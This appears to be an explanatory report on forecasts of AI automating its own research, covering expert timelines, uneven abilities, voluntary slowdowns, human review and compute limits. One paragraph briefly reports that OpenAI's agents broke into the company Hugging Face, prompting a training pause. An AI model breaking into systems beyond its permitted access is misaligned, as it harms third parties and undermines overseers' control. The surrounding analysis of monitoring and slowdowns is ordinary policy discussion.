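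The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects faster progress than he did earlier in 2026, when he thought superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) was most of a decade away. On 13 November he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he changed his mind was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. His forecast therefore depends on similar methods working in AI research, where an experiment may take weeks and a good result on a small model may fail on a large one.

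Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2021, now thinks a very fast change is quite possible. TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He is mainly concerned about AI speeding up its own development, so his estimate depends on this feedback loop becoming much stronger than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

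In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is so late partly because the debate was about AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which Erdil and others found that returns to software research were too low to sustain an acceleration without further feedback, and warned that data could become scarce. Long timelines are reasonable on those assumptions. Even so, a 20% chance within about two years is high for someone whose median date is 2040.

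### Could uneven ability make the end gradual?

Full automation requires AI to do every part of the work on a product, so the weakest ability matters more than the average. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) describes models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. Different products also need different abilities. If AI can take over scripts in one year, simple websites in the next and payment systems much later, the industry will change gradually even if the work on each kind of product changes suddenly.

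For a single product, however, AI's uneven abilities can make the last step to full automation more sudden. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a payment system, and people do the rest because of a single weakness, such as AI's poor judgment about when a design has to change. A new model that fixes the weakness would let AI take over the remaining 10% at once. Anthropic suggests that models may lack research judgment for a time and then acquire it, as they did with the ability to explain jokes.

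This reply works only if one or two missing abilities hold back most of the remaining work. But the gaps in AI's ability to build whole products seem more varied, from finding out what users need to maintaining code. If AI closes these gaps separately, the last tenth of the work will shrink in several steps. The main reason to take a sudden end seriously is that a general improvement in judgment might help with all of them.

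### Could people choose to keep checking?

People may stay involved in software development even after AI could do it without them. A law could require a named engineer to approve changes to a payment system, and AI companies may choose to slow their own research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how far companies trust their ability to monitor AI. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies adopt shared safety standards.

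Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August it restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. Within a week, the computing power that Astra used in that kind of training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. So the restrictions slowed one line of research much more than research overall.

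Competition makes a broader slowdown harder to maintain. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Anthropic argues that a real pause would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped, which would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

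Human review can also postpone a surge instead of preventing it. Suppose a bank checks AI's work for five years while the AI keeps improving. If the bank then stops checking, its programming will speed up much more abruptly than if it had relaxed its checks a little each year. Review makes the last steps to full automation gradual only if people reduce it gradually, as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up.

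### Could computing power run short?

Even perfect AI researchers would need chips to run on and for their experiments. Suppose, for example, that the pace of research is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Doubling the pace with the same chips then takes four times the labour, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace only tenfold. If labour and chips were useful only in fixed proportions, extra labour alone would add nothing. OpenAI's staff seem to feel this constraint. When they were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

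One reply is that AI can find ways to do more with the same chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training and experiments, and better judgment would make some experiments unnecessary. METR tentatively found no near-term bottleneck at Anthropic, which fits this reply. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms have historically improved while computing power was also growing, and that electricity and money may limit that growth in future. Nobody knows how quickly algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

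A shortage of chips may matter less for programming than for superintelligence, because fully automating programming might need only a few more generations of ordinary improvement. But a shortage could still slow the spread of full automation. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, more than most employers pay a programmer per day. If the first AI that can run a whole product costs that much, companies will initially use it only for especially valuable work, then more widely as the price falls. The price of a given level of coding ability has sometimes fallen very fast, so this delay could be short.
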